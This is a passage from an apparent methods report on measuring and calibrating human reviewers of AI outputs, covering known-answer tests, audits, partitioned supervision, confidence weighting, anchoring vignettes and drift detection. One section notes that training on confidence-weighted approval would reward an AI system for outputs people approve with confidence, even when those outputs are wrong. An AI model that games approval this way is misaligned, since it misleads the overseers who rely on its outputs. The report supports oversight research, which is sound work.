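Small teams can't measure either result well. With twelve reviewers, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.23 to 0.79. With 100 reviewers, the range would be 0.22 to 0.55, so companies would learn much more by pooling their results. For the gap between averages, the number of domains matters most, because four domains give only four gaps however many people take the test.

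The held-out domain should differ from the others about as much as the target does. If the company calibrates its reviewers on three kinds of security report and holds out a fourth, a good result is little reason to trust their verdicts on biology. A domain whose answers became available only recently, after years of dispute, probably resembles the target best. If the company uses a held-out result to improve its test, for example by changing the planted faults, it needs a fresh domain to check the revised test.

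### Shrinking a score

Unless the correlation is 1, reviewers' results will tend to regress towards the average on a new task, so the company should shrink each score towards the average before using it:

predicted position on the target = correlation × position on the known-answer tasks

In the overconfidence experiments with baseball fans, the correlation was 0.12 for overestimating one's score and 0.68 for a measure of certainty. An overseer who is one standard deviation above average on the known-answer task should therefore be only 0.12 standard deviations above average on the target under the first correlation, and 0.68 under the second.

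If false-approval rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on both kinds of task, a reviewer who is 10 points worse than average on the test should be about 1 point worse than average on the target at a correlation of 0.12, and about 7 points worse at 0.68. These predictions are rough, because knowing the test score reduces the uncertainty about the reviewer's false-approval rate on the target by less than 1% at the lower correlation and about 27% at the higher one.

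The company can use the shrunken scores to estimate how much selecting reviewers would help. If it keeps only the best-scoring quarter of a large group of applicants, their average test score will be about 1.27 standard deviations better than the group's. On the target, their false-approval rate should be about 1.5 percentage points lower than the group's if the correlation is 0.12, and 8.6 points lower if it is 0.68. With the lower correlation, the company might do better to keep everyone and have two people read each report.

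Shrinking can't supply the average itself. The formula places a reviewer relative to the team's average on the target, and nobody knows that average.

### Paying for the truth on target reports

The company can find the answers for some target reports if it spends enough time or money. It can choose a few at random and pay for a long expert review, repeat the experiment, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. Since these reports are a random sample of the ones it cares about, the results apply to the rest without any assumption about transfer.

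Such an audit can also directly measure the share of approved reports that are faulty, which is what the company most wants to know. If the company checks 100 randomly chosen approved reports and finds five faulty, then about 5% of approved reports are faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. The company doesn't need to estimate separately how often reviewers approve good and faulty work, or apply a correction formula.

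The disadvantage is that audits take a lot of specialist time. At 40 hours per report, 100 audits take 4,000 hours, about two months' work for twelve people. Measuring a false-approval rate this way takes even longer, because the company has to audit about ten reports for each faulty one it finds.

The held-out checks help to decide whether money is better spent on more known-answer reports or on auditing target reports. Suppose they show that predictions of the team's false-approval rate are typically wrong by 15 percentage points when the company moves to a new domain. More known-answer reports can't reduce that error. If audits find n faulty target reports, the typical error of the resulting estimate is √(f(1 − f) / n), where f is the false-approval rate. This is 15 points when f is 20% and n is 7, so seven faulty target reports give about as accurate an estimate as an unlimited number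 of known-answer reports. Finding seven takes about 70 audits, or 2,800 hours.

If the predictions are typically wrong by only 5 points, the company would need 64 faulty target reports to match that accuracy. Finding them would take about 640 audits and 25,600 hours, more than the whole team works in a year, so known-answer tests are the better choice. They are also the only option when nobody can establish the truth, or when the answer will come too late to matter. After a two-year wait, the company may learn something about a reviewer, but it will learn little about the mixture of faults in a model it has since replaced.

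Audits can also fail. Auditors who see the original verdict may defer to it, so the company should hide it from them. Auditors may also miss the same kinds of faults as the reviewers, so repeating an experiment is more valuable than rereading the report. And an audit of 100 reports will probably miss a kind of fault that occurs once in a thousand reports, even if it is the most dangerous kind.

Sometimes no specialist knows enough to find the right answer, but several can each rule out a wrong one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers. For a question with K possible answers, they pick one answer at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is right. A cardiologist, for instance, might say only that the patient doesn't have heart disease. Among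 the questions where the specialist says no, let q be the share in which the AI chose something other than the answer ruled out. The AI's accuracy is then

A = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

If there are four possible answers and q is 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The method needs about 3.9 times as many partial answers as full ones for the same precision. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the two kinds of answer. The company could apply the method to approved reports alone to estimate how many are right. But the method works only if the questions have a fixed list of answers and each specialist judges their own option correctly.

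### Weighting verdicts by confidence

In its agenda, AISI asks whether developers could align AI systems better by weighting human verdicts by raters' confidence. It suggests giving less weight either to verdicts a rater is unsure of or to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated. It also asks whether pooling several raters' weighted verdicts would help, whether raters should discuss a case first, and whether they can learn how much time each case deserves.

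Giving less weight to some people is useful only if their confidence calibration is similar on the known-answer and target tasks, and there is moderate evidence that it is. Giving less weight to some verdicts requires raters' resolution to carry over to the target tasks, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Suppose that on known-answer reports, a reviewer's "sure" verdicts are right 90% of the time and "unsure" ones 60%. If verdicts are independent and sound and faulty reports are equally common, the correct weight for each verdict is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. A sure verdict then gets 2.20 and an unsure one 0.41, so one sure verdict outweighs five unsure ones. If sure verdicts are right only 75% of the time on the target task, while unsure ones stay at 60%, a sure verdict should get only 1.10, and three unsure verdicts should outweigh it. A company that kept the old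 weights would side with the sure reviewer too often.

This risk is greater when the weighted verdicts also serve as the reward in training. The AI system would then get the most reward for outputs that people approve with confidence, and people already become more confident in their mistakes after a model has trained on approval. The agenda poses these as open questions. The company can test them by comparing weighted and unweighted verdicts on reports from a domain that played no part in setting the weights.

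### Judgments with no fact to find

The questions in AISI's agenda concern outputs whose quality is knowable in theory. Reviewers also make judgments that have no right answer, such as how clearly a report is written or how serious a rude reply is. The company can't use an answer key to detect bias in these judgments, but it can still check whether two reviewers who give the same mark mean the same thing by it.

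Survey researchers have the same problem. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". On average, the Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

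King and colleagues added anchoring vignettes to find out how each person used the scale. These are short descriptions of imaginary people, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. All the characters lacked clean drinking water. One was supporting an opposition candidate who was likely to win and had promised to fix the problem. Another couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. The researchers then replaced each person's answer about themselves with its position among that person's ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes, there are seven possible positions, from below the lowest vignette to above the highest.

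The adjustment reversed the result. The Mexicans now had more say than the Chinese, and 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below the character who suffered in silence.

The company can use fixed reports in place of the imaginary people. Every reviewer marks the same two reports for clarity, one fairly poor and one good, and the company places each new report relative to them:

position = (mark for new report − mark for poor report) / (mark for good report − mark for poor report)

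If one reviewer gives the fixed reports 4 and 8 and a new report 7, the new report's position is 0.75, or three quarters of the way from the lower mark to the higher. A harsher reviewer who gives the fixed reports 2 and 6 and the new one 5 also places it at 0.75, so the two reviewers agree despite their different marks. The adjustment removes differences in how people use the scale, but not preferences they share. If every reviewer finds confident writing clearer than it is, confident reports will still get high positions.

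The method depends on two assumptions. Each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves (response consistency), and everyone understands each vignette the same way (vignette equivalence).

In *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales*, Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2007) found evidence for response consistency in a survey of about 3,500 Irish university students. Students rated their own drinking from "mild" to "extreme", stated how many drinks they usually had, and rated the drinking of imaginary students who had a given number. Among those who usually had seven to nine drinks, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same of an imaginary student who had seven to ten. Among all students, 38.7% gave that imaginary student one of those two ratings. Heavy drinkers were thus more lenient than students overall,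 but about equally lenient towards themselves and others. Adjusting for how each student used the scale raised the correlation between self-ratings and the number of drinks from 0.636 to 0.734.

The number of drinks is an unusually simple fact to compare with a rating, and van Soest and colleagues caution that vignettes may work less well where the facts are more ambiguous. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested the assumption that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. They studied older people in England, using memory and reasoning tests for 1,782 people and walking speed and physical limitations for 1,280, and compared how people rated themselves, given these results, with how they rated the vignettes.

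| Test of whether people used the scale alike | Memory and concentration | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter test | Rejected (p = 0.003) | Rejected (p < 0.001) |
| Weaker test | Not rejected (p = 0.287) | Rejected (p = 0.026) |

The stricter test assumes that the objective measures capture all relevant differences between groups and that everyone interprets the vignettes the same way. The weaker test relies less on these assumptions, so its result for mobility is strong evidence against response consistency in that area. For memory, different interpretations of the vignettes may explain the conflict, since Bago d'Uva and colleagues also rejected vignette equivalence for both mobility and memory.

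People may have reasons to distort reports about themselves that don't apply when they judge strangers. People under 65 who weren't working reported more trouble with memory than their test scores implied, but they weren't stricter when rating the people in the vignettes. An overseer who judges only the work of other people or machines has less reason to use two standards, unless they helped build the system under review.

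Later tests of both assumptions gave mixed results. *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, 2011) found that response consistency held for sleep. For mobility, concentration, breathing and mood, the analysis rejected either response consistency or other assumptions the analysis depended on. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) used health surveys of more than 50,000 people in ten countries, plus a similar American survey. Its results on response consistency were encouraging, but people from different countries and social groups seemed to read the same vignette as describing different levels of health. For example, people in a rich country might see a yearly visit to the doctor as a sign of good care, while people in a poor country might see it as a sign of illness.

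Differences in interpretation are probably the greater danger for overseers too. A statistician and a security specialist may notice different things in the same fixed report, and the adjustment would then treat a difference in understanding as a difference in strictness. Simple, concrete fixed items reduce this risk. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions with the same objective answer for everyone. It measured both general habits in using scales and habits specific to one aspect of well-being among about 3,350 crowd workers, and found substantial differences between people. The company could use the same design to check whether a reviewer who marks clarity harshly also marks everything else harshly.

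A company with many overlapping ratings can estimate strictness without special fixed items. In the model that Sachdeva applies to ratings of hate speech, the log-odds of choosing one answer over the next lower one are

θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ the difficulty of the survey question, α the rater's severity and τ the threshold for that answer. If one rater has a 73% chance of choosing the higher answer, a rater whose severity is one unit greater has a 50% chance. The model can adjust for this difference, but it can't show which of the two raters is too strict.

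### Signs that a calibration has lapsed

A new version of the AI system is the clearest reason to recalibrate, but reviewers and their work can also change between versions. Known-answer tests are a slow way to detect these changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-approval rate from 20% to 30%, the company needs about 290 faulty reports in each of two tests. The team would take a year to read that many through hidden tests alone.

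The approval rate on ordinary work gives a much earlier warning, because every report counts towards it. With more than 400 ordinary reports a month, a change of six percentage points from one month to the next would stand out. Either the reports or the reviewers could have changed. To tell which, the company can put some older reports back in the queue, giving each to a reviewer who hasn't seen it. If the team approves those as often as before, the new reports probably differ from the old ones.

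Another warning sign is a widening gap between how reviewers handle hidden tests and how they handle ordinary work. If they start to spend longer on test reports, or do much better on old test items than on fresh ones, this suggests that they have learned to recognise the tests. Scores can also go out of date without any cheating as reviewers gain experience. The fact-checking raters, for example, stopped benefiting from AI help once they had more practice.

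Audits of target reports provide the strongest evidence. If reviewers still catch 80% of planted faults but audits find more and more faulty reports among those they approved, the planted faults no longer represent the real ones. An audit may also find a kind of fault that fits none of the test's categories, for which the company has no measured false-approval rate. The company should then add examples of that fault to the test and measure how often reviewers miss them, rather than use the average rate for other faults.
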